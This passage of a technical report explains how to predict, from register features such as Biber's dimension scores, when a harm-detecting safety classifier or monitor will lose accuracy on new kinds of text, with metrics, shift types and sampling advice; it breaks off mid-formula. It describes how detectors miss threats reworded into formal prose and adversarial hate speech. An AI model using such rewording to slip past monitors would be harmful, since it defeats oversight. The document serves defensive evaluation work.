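# Predicting from register features when a safety classifier will fail on new kinds of text

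## The prediction problem: a trained detector meets a new kind of text

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, or another model's internal states, for harm or misbehaviour. Developers usually train one on text that people have labelled, such as forum comments or short prompts, and then run it on whatever text their product handles. For example, a games company might train a toxicity classifier on comments from its public forum. The classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to insult, threaten or demean somebody, and it works well on the forum. The company might then want to run it on transcripts of players' voice chat and on written incident reports that players and staff send to the support desk. It has plenty of both, but none are labelled.

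Engineers call a safety classifier a monitor when it runs on live traffic or on an AI system's outputs. The company trained and tested its classifier on the forum comments, which are the source. It wants to use the classifier on the transcripts and the reports, which are two separate targets. Transfer loss is the classifier's performance on the source minus its performance on a target, measured by a stated metric.

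A detector's good results on held-out forum comments are weak evidence of how well it will work on either target. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a text-analysis competition, used the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa as a safety classifier. The model scored 0.834 on validation data that resembled its training data but 0.448 on the competition's shifted test data, a transfer loss of 0.386.

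### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

A classifier gives each item a score and flags the item if the score is above the operating threshold, which somebody has to choose. As an example with invented counts, suppose the company sets the threshold at 0.5 and later pays people to label 1,000 forum comments and 1,000 incident reports. They find 100 harmful items in each batch.

| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
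|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments (source) | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| Incident reports (target) | 30 | 70 | 1 | 899 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. It is 0.80 on the forum and 0.30 on the reports. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. It flags 45 of 900 (5%) on the forum and 1 of 900 on the reports. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, rises from 0.64 on the forum to 0.97 on the reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. It falls from 0.84 on the forum to 0.71 on the reports.

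Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, barely changes (0.935 to 0.929), because nine items in ten are harmless and the classifier passes nearly all of them. This happened in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fan communities around romance games, where OpenAI's moderation service had an accuracy of 0.95 on Reddit posts but a recall of 0.06.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose that the impersonal prose of incident reports lowers every report's score by the same amount, harmful or harmless. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but most of the harmful reports now score below the 0.5 threshold. Both rows of the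 table are consistent with such a shift. If the scores of each class follow bell curves of equal width (on a suitable scale), both rows come from a detector with an AUROC of about 0.96. For the same detector and pair of collections, the transfer loss is then 0.50 by recall, 0.13 by macro-F1 and zero by AUROC.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found much the same when they ran ready-made safety classifiers on regulatory compliance cases, a subject outside those classifiers' training. Qwen3Guard ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but its F1 was only 0.158 at its built-in threshold. Resetting the threshold using ten labelled pairs raised F1 to 0.804. The best threshold can vary widely between datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), it ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 for a classifier of malicious prompts. Recall can be very sensitive to the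 threshold. When *Watch Your Language* (2023) raised the threshold on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, recall fell from 0.61 to 0.27 and then 0.05.

A detector can also get worse at ranking examples when the text is new, and a new threshold cannot fix that. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examined probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. Five of them had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad test similar to their training data, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on a harder set of requests.

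### Register and its neighbours

Forum comments, voice chat and incident reports differ in many ways, only some of which are matters of register. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, including its communicative purposes. In their account, the situation shapes the grammar. Friends in conversation say "I" and "you" and ask questions because they are talking to each other, while a news reporter addresses nobody in particular and rarely does any of this. Both use nouns and pronouns, so the registers differ in how often each feature occurs.

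Topic is what a text is about. A report of a stolen account and a report of a death threat have different topics but the same register. If two players quarrel over voice chat and then each file a complaint about it, the quarrel and the complaints share a topic but differ in register. Topic and register can be measured separately, at least roughly. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, points out that the frequencies of function words (pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and the like) reflect grammatical choices and should vary little with topic.

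A dialect belongs to a group of speakers, so a player from Glasgow and a player from Texas bring different dialects to the same voice channel. Register varies within one person. *Situating language register across the ages, languages, modalities, and cultural aspects* (Pescuma, Serova and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a German student who asks the enrolment office for a *Formular* (form) and, complaining to a friend, calls it a *Wisch* (scrap of paper). Genre, in Biber and Conrad's usage, concerns the conventions for building a complete text. These conventions may appear only once in the text, like the case number and date at the head of an incident report. Style consists of an author's or a period's preferences, such as one novelist's liking for very long sentences.

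The line between register and individual style is open to dispute. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) relays the view that authors "write in subtly different registers", which would make individual style a finer division of register. The best evidence for separating the two comes from Gracheva (2023), in *Linguistic Variation Across Texts*, who analysed texts by 112 people in seven registers, from interviews to business memos. She scored each text on a scale from spoken-style elaboration to dense information. Linguists in Biber's tradition build such scales, which they call dimensions, from features that occur together. In her data, register accounted for 76% of the variance in scores, the individual author for 1%, and age and gender for none. Her seven registers differ widely, though, and a detector might still fail because of one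 writer's habits within a single register.

Machine-learning papers use these words more loosely. Argamon complains that researchers use "register", "genre" and "text type" interchangeably and often take whatever categories a corpus supplies. "Domain" is looser still. In the study by Sadhu and colleagues, for example, it means an area of regulation. A drop in performance "across domains" may therefore have little to do with register.

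### Three kinds of shift

Here, *x* is a text and *y* is its label, harmful or harmless. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) distinguishes three simple ways a target can differ from a source.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, but the probability that a given text is harmful, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. For example, voice chat has more pronouns and fewer long nouns than the forum, but a labeller would judge the same sentence the same way in both.

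In prior shift, the share of harmful items changes, but harmful and harmless items each look the same as before. Suppose 1% of voice-chat turns are harmful, compared with 10% of forum comments. If recall stays at 0.80 and the false positive rate at 5%, the classifier now catches 80 of the 100 harmful items in every 10,000 and wrongly flags 495 harmless ones. Precision drops from 0.64 to 0.14 and macro-F1 from 0.84 to about 0.61. Such changes are common because people who build datasets deliberately search for abuse. *HateDay* (2024), which sampled a representative day of Twitter, found that hate speech was a very small proportion of posts and that earlier evaluations had overestimated how well detectors perform.

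In concept shift, the label's meaning changes, so *p(y|x)* changes. For example, a slur that would be an attack in a forum comment is evidence when quoted in an incident report, and the company would not want to flag the witness.

A register profile is the set of register scores of a text, or the distribution of those scores over a collection. It depends only on *x*, so if the labelling rule changes and the texts don't, no grammatical measurement will reveal the change. Prior shift, such as a larger share of abuse in the traffic, may change the profile slightly if abusive messages differ grammatically from others, but the profile cannot identify the cause.

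Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. In their example, put in terms of harm, the source has two overlapping clusters of text, one harmful and one harmless, and the harmful cluster has grown in the target. People may be writing more harmful things, or text of that general kind may have become more common while each text is as likely to be harmful as before. The unlabelled target is identical in both cases, but the classifier's error rate is different. So nobody can work out accuracy on the target from labelled source text and unlabelled target text without some assumption about the shift.

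The same limit applies to thresholds. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that return several plausible labels and need a separate threshold for each class. They proved that even unlimited unlabelled target text does not in general determine those thresholds. Labelled target items can determine them to within a chosen error, but the number of labels needed rises with the inverse square of that error, so halving it takes four times as many. A threshold that keeps recall at 0.80 is this kind of threshold, because it depends only on the scores of harmful items.

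Practitioners commonly avoid the problem by assuming that only the features have shifted and that *p(y|x)* is unchanged. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this assumption is common when performance is estimated without labels. Importance weighting, for instance, gives more weight to source examples whose features are common in the target, then recomputes performance on the reweighted source. A forecast from register features rests on the same assumption, so at best it warns of covariate shift.

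### The hypothesis and its mechanisms

Register distance, *D*, measures how far apart the register profiles of two collections are. The hypothesis is that a larger distance between source and target means a larger expected transfer loss, *L*, when other factors, *Z*, are held equal. These factors are the detector, the share of harmful items, the labelling rules, the topic, the language and the length of the texts. In symbols, E[*L* | *D*, *Z*] rises with *D*. This is a trend over many pairs of collections, so a single pair can be an exception. No published study has tested the trend directly.

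The condition "other things equal" is important here because factors besides register can affect how well a classifier transfers. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews an experiment in which classifiers moved between four Twitter datasets and lost anywhere from 2 to 30 points of macro-F1. Register is unlikely to have differed enough to explain that range, and the datasets did differ in what they counted as abuse. The review also describes a pair of datasets where transfer worked better in one direction than in the other, which a distance that is the same in both directions cannot predict.

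*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports two suggestive results, though on text drift in general and not register. The team set the thresholds of toxicity classifiers to reach a recall of 0.85 on the source data, and measured drift by comparing the frequencies of short character sequences. Between earlier and later comments from the same collection, drift was 0.08 and recall held at 0.845. Between the Jigsaw comments and DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers, drift was 0.28 and recall fell to 0.71. Recall fell more where drift was larger, as the hypothesis would predict, but these are only two points, and DynaHate was difficult by design. Neither shift triggered the drift alarm, which the team had set at 0.30.

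Grammar may matter to a harm detector because the detector has learned register as a shortcut. On a forum, abuse tends to be short and to address somebody as "you", while harmless comments more often explain something. A classifier can therefore score well by responding partly to involvement, meaning how interactive a text is and how much stance it expresses, as opposed to how densely it packs in information. Testing on more forum comments will not expose this, because the shortcut works there. The detector should raise many more false alarms in voice chat, where nearly everything is involved, and its recall should fall sharply in incident reports, where almost nothing is.

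Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026), in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*, report a related shortcut in text chat from the game World of Tanks. A classifier built on toxic-bert, a language model already trained on general online toxicity, reached a macro-F1 of 0.315, against 0.544 for one built on plain BERT. The team attributes this to toxic-bert associating words such as "kill" and "destroy" with toxicity, when they are routine instructions in a tank battle. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team froze toxic-bert and trained only a small classifier on top, and apparently did not restrict BERT in the same way. The use of "kill" also reflects the topic of the chat as much as its register.

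The other possibility is that the detector never saw harm expressed in the new register. Forum posts include many threats like "I'm going to find you" but probably none like "The undersigned is aware of the complainant's home address and intends to visit." Yin and Zubiaga cite an error analysis that found rare and unknown words in 30% of the harmful items that several models missed on Wikipedia and 43% of those they missed on Twitter. That evidence is about vocabulary, in models older than today's, and unfamiliar grammar may cause fewer errors. The AUROC can help distinguish the two mechanisms. A shortcut that pushes all scores up or down together doesn't lower the AUROC, and a new threshold fixes most of the problem. If the detector was never trained on such threats, it scores them like harmless text, so the AUROC falls and the company needs new training examples.

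The hypothesis could fail because a large model may already be insensitive to register. Its pretraining data includes huge amounts of conversation, news, fiction and official letters, so it may represent a threat in much the same way however the threat is worded. A large register distance could then cause almost no loss in performance. Results from Sadhu and colleagues offer some support. They built a probe from a language model's activations, using labelled pairs from ten collections, and tested it on an eleventh, a set of regulatory cases. The probe's AUROC was 0.783, against 0.523 for a classifier that used only word frequencies. But when they held out each of the eleven collections in turn, both methods averaged 0.728, and on a set of legal questions the word-frequency classifier scored 0.865 against the probe's 0.549. The language model was small, at about one billion parameters, and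 the collections differed in topic and in the meaning of the label as well as in register, so the results don't show how a much larger model would handle a change of register alone.

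## Measuring the register of a text

Testing the hypothesis requires a numerical measure of register. The standard method is multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber developed and set out in his 1988 book *Variation across Speech and Writing*. The method counts grammatical features in each text and combines the counts into a few scores. The games company could use these scores to compare its forum comments, voice-chat transcripts and incident reports on the same scales without labelling any of them.

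### From counts to dimension scores

Biber chose 67 features, such as first-person pronouns, contractions, passives and prepositions, that earlier research had linked to particular functions. A program tags each word with its part of speech and then finds the features by rule. Longer texts tend to contain more of each feature, so the program converts the counts to rates, usually per 1,000 words. Average word length and the type/token ratio are the only two of the 67 that are not counts. The type/token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

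The rates still can't simply be added up, because some features are far more common than others. A textbook case study, *Conversation and speech in American English*, works through the whole method on 125 texts. Ordinary nouns occur about 210 times per 1,000 words in those texts, and questions with a *wh*-word less than once. The analyst therefore standardises each rate against a reference corpus. If *F* is the rate in a text, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that feature in the reference corpus, then

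*z* = (*F* − *μ*) / *σ*

A *z* of +1 means that the text uses the feature one standard deviation more than the average reference text.

Biber used factor analysis to find which features go together. For example, texts with many contractions also tend to have many uses of "you" and few nouns. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between all pairs of features and looks for a small number of underlying variables, or factors, that could account for them. Each feature gets a loading on each factor, which shows how strongly the two are associated. According to the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*, Biber ran this on a large collection of British writing, 87 spoken texts and some letters. He then named each factor based on what its features had in common, so the names are interpretations, although the groupings come from the data.

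A text's score on a dimension is the sum of the *z*-scores of the features with positive loadings, minus the sum for those with negative loadings. Each feature counts only towards the dimension where its loading is largest. Features have equal weight in the score whatever the size of their loadings, so on the first dimension a verb like "think" (loading 0.96) counts as much as a preposition at the end of a clause (0.43).

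| Dimension | Typical features | Registers with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved against informational production | "I", "you", contractions; against nouns, prepositions, long words | Conversation |
| 2. Narrative against non-narrative concerns | Past tense, "he", "she", "they" | Fiction |
| 3. Explicit against situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses, nouns such as "termination"; against adverbs of time and place | Official documents |
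| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | "Will", "must", "if", verbs such as "urge" | Professional letters, editorials |
| 5. Abstract against non-abstract information | Passives, "therefore", "however" | Academic prose, official documents |
| 6. Online informational elaboration (information packed in while speaking) | *That*-clauses, "this" and "those" before a noun | Speeches |

Biber also found a seventh factor, but it rests mainly on "seem" and "appear", and most studies leave it out.

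An auditor can score a text on Biber's dimensions without repeating the factor analysis, by counting the features, standardising the counts with his published means and standard deviations, and adding them up on each dimension. The scores can then be compared with those of hundreds of registers that other researchers have measured. A new factor analysis would suit the company's own texts better, but its scores couldn't be compared with published figures.

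### Dimension 1: involved against informational

Dimension 1 is the most important for this topic because it covers both involvement and informational density. It has 28 features, far more than any other dimension. The 23 with positive loadings include "I" and "you", contractions, questions, negation with "not", hedges such as "sort of", emphatics such as "really", and private verbs, which describe thoughts and feelings ("know", "think", "feel"). The five with negative loadings are nouns, long words, prepositions, a varied vocabulary and attributive adjectives (those placed before a noun, as in "serious incident").

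On Biber's scale, telephone and face-to-face conversations score around +35. Official documents are at the other end, between −15 and −20 on the chart in lecture slides from the National University of Singapore (2004). The company's voice chat probably lies towards the conversation end, and its incident reports towards the official-document end.

Written texts can score higher on the scale than spoken ones. Personal letters score higher than interviews and spontaneous speeches, and romance fiction scores slightly higher than radio and television broadcasts. The Bamberg guide attributes a text's score to its purpose and to whether the author produced it in real time or could edit it. Authors can usually edit informational texts, but an interview is informational and happens in real time, so it gets an intermediate score.

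### A worked example

Suppose a player writes two 200-word versions of the same threat to visit another player's home. The chatty version begins "I've got your address and I'm coming round." The other reads like an incident report: "The undersigned is aware of the complainant's home address and intends to visit." The counts below are invented, but the means and standard deviations come from the American case study, so the scores are on its scale, not Biber's.

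In a 200-word text, one occurrence is a rate of 5 per 1,000 words. The chatty version has ten second-person pronouns, a rate of 50. The reference mean is 8.69 and the standard deviation is 12.54, so *z* = (50 − 8.69) / 12.54 = 3.29.

| Feature | Reference mean (SD) | Chatty: count | Chatty: *z* | Report-like: count | Report-like: *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private verbs | 13.08 (8.50) | 6 | 1.99 | 2 | −0.36 |
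| Omitted "that" | 2.72 (6.14) | 2 | 1.19 | 0 | −0.44 |
| Contractions | 11.04 (15.72) | 9 | 2.16 | 0 | −0.70 |
| Present-tense verbs | 41.86 (20.53) | 18 | 2.34 | 8 | −0.09 |
| Second-person pronouns | 8.69 (12.54) | 10 | 3.29 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Negation with "not" | 7.10 (4.83) | 3 | 1.64 | 1 | −0.43 |
| "This", "that" as pronouns | 6.50 (6.06) | 2 | 0.58 | 0 | −1.07 |
| Emphatics | 5.20 (3.89) | 2 | 1.23 | 0 | −1.34 |
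| First-person pronouns | 18.42 (20.26) | 12 | 2.05 | 0 | −0.91 |
| "It" | 9.60 (8.14) | 3 | 0.66 | 1 | −0.57 |
| "Be" as main verb | 18.04 (6.91) | 4 | 0.28 | 3 | −0.44 |
| Discourse markers ("well") | 2.10 (2.78) | 1 | 1.04 | 0 | −0.76 |
| Indefinite pronouns | 2.85 (2.61) | 1 | 0.82 | 0 | −1.09 |
| "Can", "could", "may", "might" | 5.11 (2.62) | 1 | −0.04 | 1 | −0.04 |
| Nine rarer features, together | 0.45 to 1.58 each | 0 | −7.54 | 0 | −7.54 |
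| **Sum of positive features** | | | **11.69** | | **−16.47** |
| Nouns | 209.61 (71.20) | 24 | −1.26 | 58 | 1.13 |
| Average word length (letters) | 4.58 (0.69) | 3.8 | −1.13 | 5.4 | 1.19 |
| Prepositions | 95.02 (31.70) | 11 | −1.26 | 26 | 1.10 |
| Attributive adjectives | 49.05 (26.26) | 3 | −1.30 | 16 | 1.18 |
| **Sum of negative features** | | | **−4.95** | | **4.60** |
| **Dimension 1 score** | | | **16.64** | | **−21.07** |

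The table leaves out the type/token ratio. Short texts repeat fewer words than long ones, so the ratio for a 200-word passage isn't comparable with a reference mean from longer texts.

The two versions make the same threat but are 37.7 points apart. In the case study, conversation averages +28.96, public speech +14.63 and academic prose −9.24. The figure for academic prose is probably too high, because standardised scores should average zero over the reference texts, and with these numbers of texts they do so only if academic prose is closer to −14. Even so, the report-like version scores lower than typical academic prose, partly because 200 words are too few to contain many of the rarer features, whose absence lowers each version's score by 7.54 points.

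Each occurrence of a rare feature also has a large effect. Suppose the writer of the chatty version changes "I've got your address" to "I know where you live." "Where you live" is a *wh*-clause, one of the nine rarer features, with a standard deviation of only 0.60. That clause adds 8.3 points, as much as 21 extra uses of "you".

### Orality, involvement and informational density

Orality, or how speech-like a text is, can be measured on its own scale, although researchers often use Dimension 1 for this. German linguists commonly use a model by Peter Koch and Wulf Oesterreicher that separates a text's medium from how speech-like its language is. A printed interview, for example, is written but its language is close to speech, while a formal address is the reverse. *A scale of conceptual orality and literacy* (Emmrich, 2025) turns this model into a score that a program can calculate.

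Two other linguists had earlier scored texts by adding up features of spoken style. Their eight texts scored either 29 or more, or below 5. Features such as interjections are close to zero in nearly all formal writing, so they can't rank one formal text against another. Emmrich therefore added features of written style and standardised all the features. He then applied principal component analysis to 24 texts with about 300,000 words and punctuation marks. This finds the weighted combination of features along which the texts differ most, which he used as the scale. Unlike a Biber score, the scale gives some features more weight than others. The texts are historical German from several periods, so the scale also picks up some changes in the language over time and would need refitting before anyone used it on German voice chat.

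Orality, involvement and low informational density usually occur together, and voice chat probably has all three, but a text can have some of them without the others. A help page that tells players "You can change your password under Settings" addresses the reader directly but doesn't sound like speech. A player who tells a long story over voice chat may use very speech-like grammar but rarely say "I" or "you". A lawyer's letter might say "You have failed to comply with clause 4 of the settlement agreement", which addresses the reader directly but is dense with information.

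Dimension 1 treats involvement and density as opposites because they were opposites in most of Biber's texts. The lawyer's letter would get a middling score, and so would a text with little of either. An auditor can avoid this confusion by reporting the two sums separately. In the worked example, they are 11.69 and −4.95 for the chatty version, and −16.47 and 4.60 for the other. As a rough proxy for orality in English, an auditor could add up only the features that come from speaking in real time, such as contractions, discourse markers and omitted "that". Someone would first have to check this score against real transcripts.

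Informational density is also different from grammatical complexity. Biber and Gray (2011), in *Is conversation more grammatically complex than academic writing?*, argue that conversation and academic writing are both complex, but in very different ways. Conversation is more complex by the traditional measure, which counts clauses embedded in other clauses. A readability formula or a count of subordinate clauses is therefore a poor substitute for counting nouns and prepositions when measuring density.

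### Tools for counting the features

Biber's tagging program is not public. Nini rebuilt the 1988 version from Biber's description and released it as the Multidimensional Analysis Tagger. It counts the 67 features, places a text on Biber's dimensions and assigns it to the closest of eight text types. It is the simplest choice for an auditor who wants scores on the 1988 scale.

Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025) released two newer tools in *Neurobiber*. BiberPlus is a rule-based program that finds 96 features, the original 67 plus 29 from later research. It can report each feature's rate, or it can split a text into chunks of, say, 100 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and report the fraction of chunks that contain the feature. A feature that appears in two of five chunks has a value of 0.4.

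Neurobiber is a neural network that the team trained to predict BiberPlus's output. It processes 117,000 tokens a second, about 56 times as fast as Nini's tagger, although Neurobiber ran on a GPU and Nini's tagger on a single CPU. The team estimates that eight of these GPUs could tag 1.1 trillion tokens of web text in under two weeks.

Neurobiber's macro-F1 of 0.97 measures its agreement with BiberPlus, not with human annotators. If the BiberPlus rules mislabel one construction as another, Neurobiber has learned the same error, and reproducing it raises the score.

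Neurobiber also reports only whether a feature is present, which makes it poorly suited to measuring density. Even the text with the fewest nouns in the American case study has about eight per 100 words, so nearly every chunk of every text contains a noun. The same is true of prepositions. Still, when Alkiek and colleagues applied principal component analysis to Neurobiber's output for a large set of web pages, one component separated discussion forums from encyclopedia articles and technical reports, much as Dimension 1 does. Neurobiber is good enough for a quick survey of a large collection, but an auditor who needs density scores would do better with a tool that reports rates.

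The best evidence on accuracy, as judged by people, is for a different program. Le Foll and Shakir, in *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, had two people check more than 61,000 tags in 60 British and American texts. Of the tags that counted towards a feature, 97.1% were correct, but twelve of the 74 features had precision or recall below 90%. The least accurate included *wh*-questions, omitted "that" and prepositions at the end of a clause. All three are Dimension 1 features, and two are among the nine rarer ones. Wrongly tagging one *wh*-question in a 200-word passage shifts the passage's score by 4.5 points.

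| Tool | Features | Output | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional Analysis Tagger | 67 | Rates and scores on Biber's dimensions | Matches the 1988 program with minor differences |
| BiberPlus | 96 | Rates, or presence in each chunk | 225 automated tests of its rules |
| Neurobiber | 96 | Presence only | Macro-F1 of 0.97 against BiberPlus |
| MFTE | 74, and over 70 optional | Rates | 97.1% of tags correct by human check |

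The MFTE made more errors on online and spoken text (about 3.4%) than on fiction and academic writing (about 2.1%). The gap is small, but part of a measured difference between voice chat and incident reports could be tagging error. Transcription can add to this error. Le Foll and Shakir note that taggers often mistake "um" and "er" for nouns, so a transcript that includes every hesitation may look denser than a tidied one of the same conversation. The company should therefore use one tool and one transcription style throughout.

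### Scores or labels

The company could instead use a classifier that gives each text a register label, such as "news report" or "interactive discussion". Labels are easier to explain than scores. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, trained such classifiers on web pages that people had sorted into 25 registers. Across 16 languages, the best one had an average F1 of 0.79.

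Much of the remaining error comes from the categories themselves. When the team removed documents with uncertain labels, F1 rose above 0.90. A monitor can't skip the difficult texts, so 0.79 is the more realistic figure. People also disagree about web registers. In the English part of the data, at least three of four annotators chose the same label for only 69% of texts. Up to a quarter of web documents are hybrids, which combine several registers. The classifiers' main difficulty was telling whether a document was a hybrid.

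Hybrid documents matter for the games company because an incident report often contains a pasted chat log. In *Analyzing register variation in web texts through automatic segmentation*, Henriksson, Hellström and Laippala (2025) split such documents with a program that tries each sentence boundary, cuts where a register classifier's predictions for the two sides differ most, and then repeats this on each part. In one example, it separated a food blogger's story from the recipe that followed. It left about 74% of documents whole. The share of text units labeled only "interactive discussion" rose from 7.6% to 11.0%, largely because the program separated reader comments from the articles above them.

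A single Dimension 1 score, like a single label, can misrepresent a text that mixes registers. If half of an incident report is formal prose and half is quoted insults, its average score describes neither half. The company should split such reports before scoring them.

Scores have two advantages over labels for predicting transfer loss: they measure differences between collections that share a label, and they show which features differ. Argamon describes register in Biber's approach as continuous, with registers at different levels of generality. Two collections labeled "interactive discussion" can still differ by 15 points on Dimension 1, which an auditor would want to know. A neural classifier learns from all the words on a page, so its labels may partly reflect topic. Labels are still useful for sorting a mixed collection into parts before measuring each one.

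### Very short texts

Many safety classifiers work on single comments or chat turns, which are much shorter than 200 words, and Dimension 1 scores are less reliable for such short texts. We can roughly estimate the effect from the reference figures in the worked example by assuming that each feature occurs independently and at random, at its average rate. Chance alone then gives the score a standard deviation of about 2 points for a 2,000-word text, about 7 points for 200 words, and about 18 points for 30 words. The 30-word figure is larger than the difference between conversation and public speech in the case study.

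The nine rarer features cause about two thirds of this variation. Without them, the standard deviation at 200 words falls from about 7 points to about 4. The gap between the two threats stays at 37.7, because neither contained any of the nine. However, the shortened score cannot be compared with published ones.

Another solution is to pool the texts. A thousand chat turns of ten words each provide 10,000 words, which is enough to estimate an average rate. Pooling works for comparing whole collections, but it hides how much individual messages vary, and the detector classifies messages one at a time.

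Clarke and Grieve (2017), in *Dimensions of Abusive Language on Twitter*, analysed 1,486 abusive tweets individually. Earlier annotators had labelled 858 of them racist and 628 sexist. Clarke and Grieve recorded only whether each feature was present in a tweet and kept the 81 features that occurred in at least 1% of tweets. These included hashtags, web links and capitalisation as well as Biber's grammatical features. Instead of factor analysis, which works on rates, they used multiple correspondence analysis, a roughly equivalent method for yes-or-no data. It finds features that tend to be present, or absent, in the same tweets.

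The first dimension mostly measured length. A longer tweet has room for more features, and scores on this dimension had a correlation of 0.72 with tweet length. Clarke and Grieve set it aside and interpreted the next three:

- The interactive dimension separates tweets with questions, "you" and emoticons from tweets full of nouns, articles and adjectives. It resembles Biber's Dimension 1.
- The antagonistic dimension separates tweets that challenge somebody directly, often with a hostile question, from tweets that complain about a group to sympathetic readers.
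- The attitudinal dimension separates tweets that express opinions, with "I", "is" and adjectives, from tweets that report events.

Setting aside the first dimension did not entirely remove the effect of length. The interactive dimension still had a correlation of −0.33 with tweet length, because longer tweets tended to be more informational. Anyone who records only the presence or absence of features in comments of varying length should check for a similar correlation.

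Sexist tweets tended to be more interactive and more attitudinal than racist ones. If that is generally true, a detector that learned from sexist abuse may miss racist abuse partly because the grammar differs. The evidence is weak, though, because only nine users wrote all the racist tweets in the source dataset, compared with 613 for the sexist ones. The difference could come from the habits of a few people. The study also included no harmless tweets, so it doesn't show how abusive tweets differ from harmless ones.

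The study's most useful finding for the company may be that abuse has no single register. Some abusers address the victim directly, and others write about the victim in informational prose. Averaging the scores of all harmful items could hide both groups, so it is better to keep each item's score.

### Other languages

The general idea of register carries over to other languages. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (Li, Dunn and Nini, 2022) compares tweets with Wikipedia articles in each of 60 languages. It measures similarity by the frequencies of common words or character sequences, chosen separately for each language. The relationship between the two registers was stable across the languages. Both registers are public writing on any topic, and they differ mainly in authorship, editing and purpose. So the result doesn't show that differences between writing and speech,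 such as between forum comments and voice chat, are equally stable.

Register features do not carry over from one language to another. Li and colleagues note that *wh*-questions are part of register in English but would not be relevant features in Farsi or Arabic. For each new language, an auditor needs a suitable list of features, a tagger that can find them, and means and standard deviations from a reference corpus in that language. The auditor also needs to check Biber's groupings, because features that occur together in English may not do so in other languages. A score of +10 in Turkish is therefore not equivalent to a score of +10 in English, but an auditor can still compare Turkish forum comments with Turkish voice chat.

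Register labels transfer more easily, because one multilingual classifier can handle many languages. When Henriksson and colleagues tested classifiers on languages missing from the training data, performance fell by 7% on average. On the eleven languages with only small test sets, F1 ranged from 0.51 to 0.82. For a language without a good tagger, the company could check a sample of the labels by hand and then use them to sort texts in that language.

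## Comparing the training text with the deployment text

Once it has register scores, the games company can compare the forum comments used to train its classifier with the voice chat and incident reports it wants to monitor. It needs a sample of each collection and a measure of the distance between them. Whichever measure it uses, a careless sample can make identical registers look different or hide a real difference.

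### Drawing the two samples

The unit of comparison should be whatever text the classifier scores at one time. If the classifier will read voice chat turn by turn, the company should compare single turns with single comments. If the deployed system will join twenty turns into one window, the unit should be the whole window.

Register scores are noisier for short texts, and length can differ a lot between collections. *EnSiTa* (Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), a machine-translation study, reports an average of 7.7 words per sentence in film subtitles and 26.1 in health documents. The company can compare texts within length bands, such as 50 to 99 words and 100 to 199. It should also report how many texts fall into each band, because a detector may do badly on short texts whatever their register.

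The source sample should come from the data that trained the classifier, even if it is old. If that data is forum comments from 2022 and the deployment text is voice chat from last month, part of the distance between them is due to time. A third sample, of last month's forum comments, helps separate the effect of time from the effect of register. The two recent samples should cover the same weeks, since an event such as a tournament can change how everybody talks.

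The target sample should be drawn at random from real traffic, not from text that an old detector flagged. Researchers often avoid random draws because so little of the text is harmful. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) expected a random draw to contain less than 1% toxic texts, so it took every text that Perspective API scored above 0.5 and equal numbers of code-review comments from each lower score band. This finds more toxic texts, but the sample's register profile then depends partly on Perspective. If Perspective gives high scores to texts full of "you", the sample will contain too many of them. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such sampling can create false links between linguistic features and the toxic label.

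*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of toxic posts about AI, drew one sample from a polarised corpus and a simple random sample from a general one. Toxic posts were so rare in the general sample that the team reported raw agreement between annotators (97.7%) instead of a figure corrected for chance. The company could likewise use a random sample for the register profile and a separate, targeted one to find harmful examples.

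It should also limit how many texts each person contributes. According to the survey, a few people had written most of the abuse in one dataset, and researchers who tried to fix this allowed at most 250 toxic comments per user.

### Four measures of distance

The standardised mean difference compares the samples on one dimension at a time:

*d* = (target mean − source mean) / *s*

Here *s* is the typical standard deviation within a collection, usually the square root of the average of the two variances. A *d* of +1 on involvement means the average target text is one standard deviation more involved than the average source text. This measure is the easiest to interpret because it shows which dimension differs and in which direction.

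The Mahalanobis distance combines several dimensions into one number and allows for the correlations between them. If **δ** is the list of differences between the two sets of means, and **Σ** is the covariance matrix within the collections, then

*D* = √(**δ**ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ **δ**)

For two dimensions with standardised differences *d*₁ and *d*₂ and correlation *r*, this becomes

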